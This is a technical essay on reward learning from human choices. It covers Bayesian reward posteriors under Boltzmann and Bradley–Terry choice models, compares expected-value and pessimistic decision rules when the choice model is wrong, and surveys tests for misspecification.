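# Robustness or expected value when a reward posterior rests on a wrong model of human choice

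## Learning a reward from human choices

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their choices, rather than from a goal written by a programmer. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a language model into an assistant. People compare answers, and the developers fit a model of what those people value, then train the language model to score well on it. The textbook method infers values by applying Bayes' rule to the choices, then picks the behaviour with the highest average reward over the remaining uncertainty. This is optimal if the assumed model of how people choose is correct. That model is usually wrong, which makes it unclear whether to keep averaging or switch to a more cautious rule that guards against bad outcomes.

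### From one comparison to a posterior

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from several language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that a recent source is worth checking. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

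That click is the only data, and it fits many accounts of the person's values. They may care about being right, like full sentences, or like the caveat. They may even prefer short answers and have clicked in haste. When someone asks a different question tomorrow, the system will still have to choose an answer.

A *reward function* scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. Here it gives a number r_θ(x, y) to each answer y to a question x, where θ stands for the unknown parameters and θ* for their true value. Even in the simplest reward model that Liu and colleagues describe, θ has one weight for each number in the language model's internal summary of the question and answer, which makes 4,096 weights for LLaMA 7B, a small open model.

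A *choice model* gives the probability that a person makes a given choice if a given reward function is theirs. Hold the observed choices D fixed and let θ vary, and the same expression becomes the *likelihood*, a measure of how well each candidate reward function accounts for what the person did. The *prior* p(θ) is the probability of each candidate before any choices come in. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

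$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')\, d\theta'}$$

The result is the *reward posterior*. Behaviour enters it only through p(D | θ), so any error in the choice model directly affects the posterior.

Almost everyone in the field fills that slot with *Boltzmann rationality*. A person facing a set of options C picks option c with probability

$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c'))}$$

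where the *rationality coefficient* β sets how closely choices track reward. With only two options the formula reduces to the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the first wins with probability σ(β × reward difference) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. For n comparisons, with y⁺ the winner and y⁻ the loser of each, the posterior is then

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{-})\,]\big)$$

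As an invented example, suppose only two reward functions are possible for the South African question. The first rewards informativeness and scores GPT-4's answer 2 points higher than the competing answer; the second rewards brevity and scores it 1 point lower. With even prior odds and β = 1, the observed click had probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88 under informativeness and σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 under brevity, so the posterior probability of informativeness is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), about 0.77. A second comparison with the same gaps and the same outcome would raise it to 0.91. Brevity would still have some probability because the choice model allows for mistakes.

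For realistic reward functions, nobody can compute the integral exactly, so the posterior is approximated with samples. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learned to play Atari games from ranked demonstrations. The researchers froze all but the last layer of the reward network and used 66 comparisons to sample 100,000 candidate reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop.

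Standard RLHF keeps a single reward function, the one that best fits the comparisons, instead of a posterior, as *RewardUQ* (2026) notes in its comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models. The usual substitutes for a posterior are an ensemble and a Laplace approximation. An ensemble trains several reward models from different random starts and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. A Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the best estimate.

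### What β does, and why the model is popular

At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose any option, whatever its reward. The likelihood is then the same for all θ, so the posterior equals the prior. At β = 1, the person chooses an option with a 1-point reward advantage 73% of the time and one with a 3-point advantage 95% of the time. RLHF papers usually write the Bradley–Terry formula without β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1. As β goes to infinity, the person's chance of error goes to zero, and each comparison becomes a hard constraint that the winner's reward is at least the loser's. In the example, a single click would then permanently eliminate brevity.

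Much of the model's appeal is that the same formula covers most of the ways people give feedback to robots, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Only the list of options and the mapping from each option to something the robot does change from case to case. A comparison has two options, while a demonstration has every path the person could have shown. When someone pushes a robot arm aside, the options are all the pushes they could have given, and each maps to the robot's planned path as that push would bend it. An off switch also fits, since the person could have left it alone. If the pieces of feedback are independent given θ, their likelihoods multiply, each with its own β. However, the modeller has to guess the list of options for feedback other than comparisons, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference.

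They also derive the formula from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose a modeller knows one thing about a person's choices: on average they fall short of the best available reward by an amount ε. Many probability distributions satisfy this. The principle is to take the one with the largest entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c), because it builds in the least additional information. Maximising entropy subject to the constraint, with β as the constraint's multiplier, gives

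$$\log p(c) = \beta\, r(c) + \text{constant}$$

which is Boltzmann rationality. The larger the shortfall ε, the smaller β. A shortfall of zero corresponds to infinite β, and the shortfall of someone choosing at random to β = 0.

The derivation is neat, but it describes the modeller's ignorance. A modeller who knows more about the errors, for example that they favour longer answers, can add a second constraint, and the same principle then gives a different formula.

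*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) collects further justifications for the Boltzmann model in order to argue against it. One comes from physics-inspired accounts in which finding the better option takes effort. Another is an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer. The Boltzmann formula satisfies this axiom because it sets those odds at exp(β × reward difference). The evidence on how people depart from the model belongs to the next stage of the problem, testing.

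### What comparisons cannot fix

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(β × constant) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a three-line derivation. With two options, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same question, so the constant can differ from question to question. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not whether either is good. This leaves the zero point of the reward undetermined, which doesn't affect a choice based on average reward but can change the choice made by a worst-case rule.

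Choices also don't determine the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which infers the rewards of players in competitive games, treats this as a basic obstacle because, without knowing how noisy the players are, no amount of data can determine the size of their rewards, and a wrong assumption about the noise produces rewards of the wrong size. Modellers fix the scale by convention. They set β to 1 or rescale the reward weights to a fixed length, as Brown and colleagues did in some of their Atari tests.

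Once β is fixed, though, comparisons reveal the sizes of reward gaps as well as a ranking. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time and C over D 88% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry with β = 1, A's reward is about 1 higher than B's, and C's is about 2 higher than D's. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what unlimited data of various kinds can determine about a reward function, and finds that Boltzmann-noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones. The error rate depends on the size of the gap and so reveals it, while error-free choices reveal only the order.

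They add that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise don't have the property. This matters because averaging over outcomes requires strengths of preference, and here those strengths come entirely from an assumption about how people make mistakes.

### Four rules for acting on the result

A *policy* π is a complete way of behaving, in this case a way of answering every question. We write V(π, θ) for the average reward π earns if θ describes what the person wants.

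The *expected-value rule* is to choose the policy with the highest reward averaged over the posterior:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid D)}\big[V(\pi, \theta)\big]$$

Because V is an average of rewards, this is the same as maximising the posterior's mean reward function, so the spread of the posterior has no effect. RLHF uses a similar rule, but it replaces the mean with a single fitted reward function and subtracts a penalty for straying too far from the language model's earlier behaviour.

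*Maximin* is the most pessimistic of the four. The designer fixes a set Θ of reward functions to take seriously and chooses the policy whose worst result across the set is best:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\theta \in \Theta}\; V(\pi, \theta)$$

The probabilities are not used here, except perhaps to choose which reward functions to include in Θ. Many posteriors give every conceivable reward function some tiny probability, so someone has to decide which ones are too improbable to include.

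Conditional value at risk, or *CVaR*, keeps the probabilities and looks only at the bad end. For a chosen share q, say the worst 5%, it is the average result within that share:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi, \theta) \,\big|\, V(\pi, \theta) \le v_q(\pi)\big]$$

where v_q(π) is the value that the policy falls below with posterior probability q. (When the posterior consists of a few discrete candidates, one of them may straddle the cut-off, and only part of its probability then counts.) Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, applied CVaR to a reward posterior and let the user mix it with the plain average in any proportion. Their case for a dial is that the stakes differ. A car that meets an unfamiliar object in the road should assume the worst, while a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern needn't. They label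 the rule by the complement of q, so their 0.95 is the worst 5%.

*Minimax regret* replaces the reward with the *regret*, the reward lost compared with the policy that would have been best under the same reward function, and makes the largest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta}\; \Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta)\Big]$$

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer minimax regret to maximin, which they find too conservative. Minimax regret penalizes a policy under a reward function only if another policy would have done better under that function. If the chosen policy's largest regret is 2, no alternative can beat it by more than 2, whichever member of Θ is true.

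The rules can lead to different choices even in a tiny problem. One example uses the posterior from the single South African comparison and three ways of answering a later batch of questions, again with invented rewards.

| Policy | Reward if informativeness counts (probability 0.766) | Reward if brevity counts (probability 0.234) | Average | Worst case | Average of worst 40% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
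| Full answer with caveats | 10 | 0 | **7.66** | 0 | 4.15 | 3 |
| One plain sentence | 8 | 2 | 6.60 | 2 | **4.49** | **2** |
| Bare name or number | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | **3** | 3.00 | 7 |

The full answer is best by expected value, the bare name by maximin, and the plain sentence by both minimax regret and CVaR at 40%. If the CVaR share is reduced to 20%, it covers only the brevity case, so the bare name is best, as under maximin. At 100%, CVaR equals expected value.

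Decision theory alone won't settle the matter. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, an economist's account of choosing policies when the evidence fits several theories, Manski (2026) reports agreement on only one principle, which is that people should never choose an option that does no better than some alternative in any possible state of the world and worse in at least one. All three policies in the table pass that test. Manski pairs expected value with decision makers who find a probability distribution credible, and maximin and minimax regret with those who don't.

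A designer with a faulty choice model doesn't fit well in either group. Bayes' rule correctly produced a distribution from its inputs, but the designer has good reasons not to believe it. Caution does not automatically help. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) states that a pessimistic score is only as informative as the posterior behind it. CVaR averages over the bad end of that posterior, and if Θ comes from the same posterior, maximin and minimax regret consider only candidates that the same likelihood has already filtered. Pessimism might correct a systematic error in the choice model, or it might only guard against uncertainty that the posterior already includes. Which rule should a designer apply to the posterior when they already know that the likelihood is wrong?

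## Why expected value is the right rule when the choice model is correct

The argument for the expected-value rule is a short proof that uses the choice model in only one step. Knowing which step that is makes it easier to judge what a designer loses when the model is wrong.

### The proof

Suppose θ* comes from the prior p(θ), and the person then makes choices D with probability g(D | θ*), where g describes how people really choose. A decision rule δ takes the data and returns a policy δ(D). Averaged over everyone the system might meet and everything they might click, the rule earns

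$$W(\delta) = \sum_{D} \sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\, g(D \mid \theta)\, V(\delta(D), \theta)$$

Now assume that the choice model is correct, so that g(D | θ) = p(D | θ). Bayes' rule then turns p(θ) p(D | θ) into p(D) p(θ | D), and

$$W(\delta) = \sum_{D} p(D) \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid D)\, V(\delta(D), \theta) \;\le\; \sum_{D} p(D)\, \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid D)}\big[V(\pi, \theta)\big]$$

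The inner sum is the posterior average reward of the policy δ picks after seeing D. It can't exceed the best average available for that D, and the expected-value rule reaches that best average for every D. So no other rule, pessimistic or not, has a higher W. *Counting Defiers* (2024), a statistics paper on what experiments reveal about individual responses, uses the same argument with a different payoff, the chance of guessing the truth. The argument works for almost any payoff. *The E-Posterior* (2023) counts this flexibility among the main attractions of Bayesian inference, since one posterior can be used for every decision problem, provided that the prior truly describes the user's beliefs.

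The substitution assumes that the choice model matches the true likelihood g. If they differ, the correct weight on each reward function is p(θ) g(D | θ), but the rule still uses p(θ) p(D | θ), so the bound no longer applies to it. In the South African example, the full answer beats the plain sentence only if informativeness has a probability above one half. The Boltzmann model gave it 0.77 after the click. But suppose that people who value brevity skim, and so click the more thorough-looking answer 95% of the time. The correct probability is then 0.48, and the plain sentence has the higher expected value, 4.89 to 4.81, but the system would still give full answers.

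### Why spread alone changes nothing

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the earlier point that only the posterior's mean reward function matters to the expected-value rule. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards,

$$V(\pi, \theta) = \sum_{s} w_{\pi}(s)\, r_{\theta}(s)$$

where s runs over the situations the policy can lead to and w_π(s) measures how often it leads there, with later visits counting for less. The weights depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on θ. Taking the average over the posterior therefore leaves them alone and replaces each r_θ(s) by its mean. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, extended the result to continuous settings.

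An answer worth 5 for certain therefore ties with one worth 0 or 10 at even odds. This sounds reckless, but the reward scale should already reflect how bad a bad outcome is. If an answer worth 0 would be a disaster, then 0 is the wrong number for it, and subtracting a further penalty for uncertainty would count the harm twice. (Spread does matter if the system can ask another question before acting, since the reply might change its choice.)

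Economists derive the expected value rule from axioms about preference. The important one is independence, which says that if someone prefers one option to another, they must still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third option. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) explain in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* that someone who satisfies the axioms acts as though they had one precise probability distribution and treats it as objective. A designer who distrusts the likelihood may reasonably refuse to do that, and there are other axioms for this case.

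### The optimizer's curse

Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate tends to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. If three options are all worth 0, and each is estimated with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With thirty options the shortfall is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011).

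Real differences between the options reduce the effect, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007 they corrected an error in their simulation. When the true values are 1 apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, although the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time.

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to combine the estimates with a prior and choose the option with the highest posterior mean, so the curse is not an argument for pessimism or against maximising under uncertainty. An option's posterior mean is the average of its true value over all the cases in which the same data could have arisen. Because the data also determine which option has the highest posterior mean, choosing that option adds no new information, and its true value still averages to its posterior mean.

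For example, suppose the true values of three options and the errors in their estimates both vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest raw estimate averages 1.20. Bayes' rule halves each estimate, so the highest becomes 0.60 on average, which matches the average true value of the chosen option. The correction doesn't change which option is chosen here, because all three estimates are equally noisy, but it can when the noise is unequal. A reader of Muehlhauser's post imagined ten boxes of coins, one with a reliable label of 50 and nine with labels that could be off by almost 20. The highest of the noisy labels was 60, but all nine of those boxes held 45 coins.

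*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, reports that Gelman and colleagues published a hierarchical Bayesian treatment similar to Smith and Winkler's a year after theirs. The best correction depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, shows that estimating the winner's value and minimising regret call for different adjustments.

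If the prior and likelihood are correct, rewards shouldn't fall short of their posterior means on average, however hard the system optimises. A persistent shortfall is evidence that one of them is wrong. But in reward learning, designers rarely observe true reward. They usually see more clicks from the same sort of people. If those people favour long answers both in training and after release, their approval will match the predictions even if the true reward falls short.

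### What pessimism costs when the posterior is right

The running example can show how much expected value caution gives up. The two reward functions still have even prior odds, the choice model is still Boltzmann with β = 1, and the three policies are the same. If the person had clicked "Jacob Zuma" instead, the probability of informativeness would have dropped to 0.14. Averaging over both possible clicks gives the following.

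| Rule | Policy after a click on the longer answer | Policy after a click on the shorter answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Full answer | Bare name | **5.68** |
| CVaR, worst 40% | Plain sentence | Bare name | 5.07 |
| Minimax regret | Plain sentence | Plain sentence | 5.00 |
| Maximin | Bare name | Bare name | 3.00 |

A system that knew the person's values would average 6.50. Maximin leads to the same choice after either click, so it makes no use of the data. The choice under minimax regret doesn't depend on the click either, but it is a better compromise.

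*Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) gives an example in which a common pessimistic rule can lose an unlimited amount of expected reward. The rule scores each action by its posterior mean minus c standard deviations. In the example, one action has a mean of 0 and no uncertainty, and all the others have a mean of cσ and a standard deviation of σ, so every action scores 0. If the rule breaks the tie in favour of the certain action, it gives up cσ of expected reward, and σ can be arbitrarily large. The uncertain actions have more upside as well as more downside, but the penalty accounts only for the downside.

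In simulations on three kinds of synthetic problem, choosing the highest posterior mean also beat an existing pessimistic algorithm, and tuning c never made the pessimistic algorithm the better of the two. The simulations compared policies by the level of regret that each stays within with 90% posterior probability. The researchers' own algorithm, which hedges by randomising between actions, beat both. The researchers also accept that penalising uncertainty is sound if the aim is to raise a low percentile of reward. The result therefore counts against pessimism as a way to reduce regret, but leaves open whether someone might want a guaranteed minimum reward for its own sake.

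### Putting the doubt into the model

All of this assumes a correct likelihood, which the designer doesn't have. A committed Bayesian has an answer to that. If the designer suspects that people favour long answers, the suspicion is itself a belief about how people choose, and it belongs in the choice model. One way to include it is a bias parameter b:

$$P(c \mid \theta, b) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(c) + b\,\ell(c)\,]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(c') + b\,\ell(c')\,]\big)}$$

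where ℓ(c) is the length of answer c. Setting b to 0 gives back Boltzmann rationality. The designer puts a prior on b, updates θ and b together, and averages over both. Another way is to list several choice models M₁, M₂ and so on, give each a probability, and use the mixture

$$p(D \mid \theta) = \sum_{k} p(M_k)\, p(D \mid \theta, M_k)$$

The same proof then holds for the wider model. Widening the model also changes the posterior mean, whereas pessimism penalizes spread and leaves the mean where the faulty model put it. If b is probably positive, a win for a long answer is weaker evidence about the person's values, so the mean moves.

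Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has defended this position in a series of forum posts about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises it hard. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong (2018) imagines an agent with a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables, each with diminishing returns. People care about five known variables and about 100 of the rest, but the agent can't tell which 100. An agent that maximises only the known five spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest. An agent that maximises the expected mean of all 105 spreads its spending, but leaves "stiff" variables, which take 40 times as much spending to raise, barely above zero. Armstrong then redefines the goal as the lowest value among the 105, to reflect the belief that losing any one of them would be terrible. If about 40 or more variables are stiff,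 people almost certainly care about at least one, and the agent maximising expected value looks after all 1,005.

The agent ends up cautious without any pessimistic rule. Its uncertainty about which variables mattered was the same in the second and third versions, but in the second it neglected the stiff ones. Its behaviour changed because of information about how bad a mistake would be, which Armstrong had to supply.

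Armstrong (2021), in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, challenges anyone who prefers a worst-case rule to give a reason for expecting it to do better. Any such reason can be added to the Bayesian mixture, which can also weigh it against other gains. An agent that maximises only the minimum can't do this weighing. If one essential variable is already below zero, it will sacrifice nearly all of another for a tiny chance of improving the first. One commenter objected that an opponent might be choosing the unknowns, as when someone lays landmines along a route, and that planning for the worst is then just good prediction. That seems right, but people clicking on answers are not usually trying to defeat the system.

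### When no listed model is true

Armstrong's argument works only if the wider model contains the truth. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, pressed this point in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). A mixture of somewhat wrong reward functions is itself a somewhat wrong reward function, and Demski asks why it should withstand hard optimisation any better than its parts. The Bayesian guarantees usually require *realizability*, meaning that at least one of the hypotheses being considered is true. Without it, a system's estimates can keep erring in the same direction even as it updates. Armstrong agreed in the comments that realizability is necessary, and proposed defining human preferences by a construction that includes the right answer among the hypotheses. Demski doubted that people have an exact utility function to include.

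Demski also warns that including the true reward function among the candidates may not be enough. If its posterior probability is below one half, the policy with the highest expected value could score terribly under it, because that policy scores so well under the other candidates. Armstrong replied that this is unlikely if the candidates assign large losses whenever something important is missing. I find Demski's warning less damaging than the first objection, because a correct posterior would lead to such sacrifices only as often as its probabilities imply.

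Those probabilities still depend on the prior. A designer whose prior puts b very close to 0 gets the old posterior back, and the choices alone may not be enough to separate bias from preference.

Schwarzer and colleagues train a network on behaviour from tasks with known rewards, so that it learns to map behaviour directly to rewards without an explicit choice model. In one simulated test, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations only reached towards the goal. Policies trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, against 90% for policies trained on the true rewards, and standard imitation methods made no progress. Consistent errors did less harm than random ones, since the network can learn to correct consistent errors if it sees enough examples. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the method approaches the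 best possible average reward, but only if people behave in deployment as they did in training. It also requires someone to know the true rewards for the training tasks.

Statisticians call a problem *M-closed* when the true model is among those considered and *M-open* when none of them is true. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, traces the second term to Bernardo and Smith's 1994 textbook and notes that a wrong likelihood is a bigger problem than a wrong prior. The prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but more data generally can't correct a wrong likelihood.

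In the M-open case, no prior over the list restores the substitution in the proof, because none of the listed likelihoods equals g. Adding an entry called "something else" doesn't help, because Bayes' rule can update a hypothesis only if it assigns a probability to each possible click, and this entry assigns none. A designer can keep adding biases as people discover them, and each real one should improve the posterior mean, but the guarantee of optimality returns only if the list eventually includes the way people actually choose.

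## Testing the choice model, and what the tests miss

A designer who suspects that the choice model is wrong has to look for several kinds of error, because a check that finds one can miss another. The table lists seven kinds.

| Error | Example | What a Boltzmann fit gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong noise level | People click in haste, but the model assumes care | The size of reward gaps, and their order if the noise varies |
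| Annotators who differ | Half want detail and half want brevity | It describes an average person who may not exist |
| Intransitive choices | People choose A over B, B over C and C over A | No reward function reproduces all three |
| Wrong list of options | A shopper never noticed the cheaper packet | It treats the cheaper packet as rejected |
| Short-sightedness | Someone puts off a task they care about | It gives the task a low reward |
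| False beliefs about consequences | Someone walks to a café that has closed | It rewards the walk instead of the coffee |
| Liking for a surface feature | People click on the longer answer | It adds length to the reward |

Boltzmann rationality allows for only one kind of mistake, a random slip that becomes rarer as the difference in reward between the options grows. Any other kind of mistake usually distorts the fitted reward function.

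A single wrong β only rescales the rewards, so it does little harm to the ranking. Noise that varies between comparisons does more harm. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, traces it to limited attention. When people split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or they may differ in a way few people noticed. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small reward gap.

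This can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right every time. Suppose people choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 90%, because only the difference between B and C is easy to see. With equal numbers of each comparison, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins. In each round of three comparisons, B averages 1.35 wins and A 1.15, so the fit ranks B first even though A beats both of the others, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't change that.

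### What the errors do in simulation

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured the damage with simulated people, since nobody knows a real person's true reward function well enough to check an inference against it. The simulated people planned using a standard recursion, in which the value of a situation is the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. The researchers altered one part of the recursion at a time. A lower discount factor made the simulated people short-sighted, distorted probabilities made them optimistic, and reshaped rewards made them averse to losses.

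The worlds were small, with 10 situations, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions, so the researchers could compute the posterior exactly. They scored it by the probability it gave to the true reward function. When the system knew the bias, every bias except loss aversion had some strength at which a person's choices revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational choices did. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they valued speed. Those who planned seven steps ahead drove in much the same way whatever they valued, so their driving revealed almost nothing about their reward function.

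The researchers then kept the biased behaviour but had the system assume Boltzmann choice with β = 10. This did far more harm than the biases had done under the correct model. In some cases the posterior was worse than the prior, so the system would have done better to ignore the person. At β = 10, a person choosing between two options 1 point apart picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices, so the system can attribute little odd behaviour to noise. A lower β would probably have done less damage. An approximate model of the bias often worked better than Boltzmann choice, whether it assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength or used one model of short-sightedness in place of another.

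A system that is wrong about which options a person had can be misled even if the person chose perfectly among them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, bigger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

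Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating paths across a grid containing lava. The robot's list of possible paths differed from the person's, and the researchers measured how much reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the right list. The median loss was zero in every condition. The mean loss was also about zero when the two lists partly overlapped and both contained the best path. It was 0.23 when the robot's list contained all of the person's paths plus a better one, and 2.06 when only the robot's list contained the best path and the person also had paths missing from that list. In the last condition, the person's choice could be the worst path on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long paths through lava. A few extreme cases produced most of that average, and the largest loss was 24.7. The researchers suggest erring towards a long list.

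Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that estimating the noise level from the data doesn't solve the problem either. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. One model treats her choices as optimal apart from noise, and estimates the amount of noise from her behavior. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. When she writes it, that probability jumps back to roughly its starting value, because the model can explain the whole sequence only as very noisy choice. A second model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards, and it never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

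### Annotators who differ, even from themselves

RLHF developers usually pool the choices of many annotators, and recent work has measured how much those annotators differ. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, found that among 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset, some stretched the 0–100 rating scale, some compressed it, and some started from a higher baseline. Raj estimated a separate stretch and baseline for each person, and pulled those estimates towards the average when the person had given few ratings. This cut the typical error in predicting people's other ratings by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Demographic groups are a poor substitute for these individual estimates. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender had a detectable effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in people's baselines.

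Individual people also rate inconsistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that when the same PRISM annotator rated two near-identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, another annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two wordings of the same request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

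The inconsistency did not average out in PluriHarms, where the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Random answering could explain part of the gap, since random ratings average near the middle of the scale, which is too low for a truly harmful prompt. Whatever the cause, a reward model trained on the pooled ratings reproduces the shift. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out these annotators produces better reward models.

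### Five checks, in order

**Calibration on known rewards.** Designers can give annotators tasks with known rewards, such as comparing answers to factual questions when the instructions are to reward accuracy alone. They then record how often people choose the better answer for each difference in reward. If Boltzmann rationality holds, the results follow a logistic curve, whose steepness gives β. In one dataset of perceptual comparisons that Xing analysed, this steepness varied sixfold between people, so a single β would have been badly wrong for many of them. Pairs that are equally accurate but differ in length can also reveal a preference for longer answers, because people should choose each answer equally often. The results carry over to ordinary use only if annotators treat factual questions the same way as requests for advice, where nobody knows the true reward.

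**Held-out prediction.** The designer fits the model to some of the comparisons and checks its predictions on the rest. Pair accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model gives the winner the higher reward, can't detect differences in how people stretch the scale, because stretching never changes which answer gets the higher reward. In Raj's tests, pair accuracy was 68.3% with and without the individual adjustments. The log-likelihood, which also penalises overconfident and underconfident predictions, improved by 5.7%, with most of the gain coming from a minority of annotators.

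A model can predict most of a person's choices correctly and still be wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but small mistakes about how the person pursues it could score lower, and a designer comparing the two by score would keep the wrong one. The designer would see the error only when a shortcut to the goal appeared and the person took it.

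**Cycle tests.** Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of a choice equal β times the reward difference, so they must cancel around any loop:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} + \log\frac{P(B \succ C)}{P(C \succ B)} + \log\frac{P(C \succ A)}{P(A \succ C)} = 0$$

where P(A ≻ B) is the probability that people choose A over B. Xing proves that a reward function can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly if and only if every loop sums to zero. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models, the sums differed from zero by more than chance would explain.

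Bradley–Terry can fail a test even when nobody has circular preferences. Suppose half of a group values A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, with β = 1, and the other half clicks at random. The group then chooses A over B 69% of the time and B over C 69% of the time. From these rates, Bradley–Terry predicts that it will choose A over C 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that the standard fit treats such differences between people as noise around a shared ranking. It studies a design in which each person compares the same pair several times. This would help separate disagreement from noise, but it assumes that the repeated answers are independent, which is doubtful if people remember what they clicked.

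Single comparisons from many anonymous annotators reveal much less about who disagrees with whom. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that pairwise choices can't in general identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Very simple mixtures are an exception. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), two types are almost always identifiable if people compare every pair among at least five items. Five items give ten choice frequencies, enough to fix nine unknowns: four reward gaps for each type and the split of people between the types.

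The test also needs loops in the data, meaning chains of comparisons that lead back to their starting point. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that tests of this kind have no power if the comparisons form a tree, which has no loops, or if they leave out the inconsistent triples. Many preference datasets contain just two answers to each question, which gives one comparison and no loop, so the test cannot work within a question.

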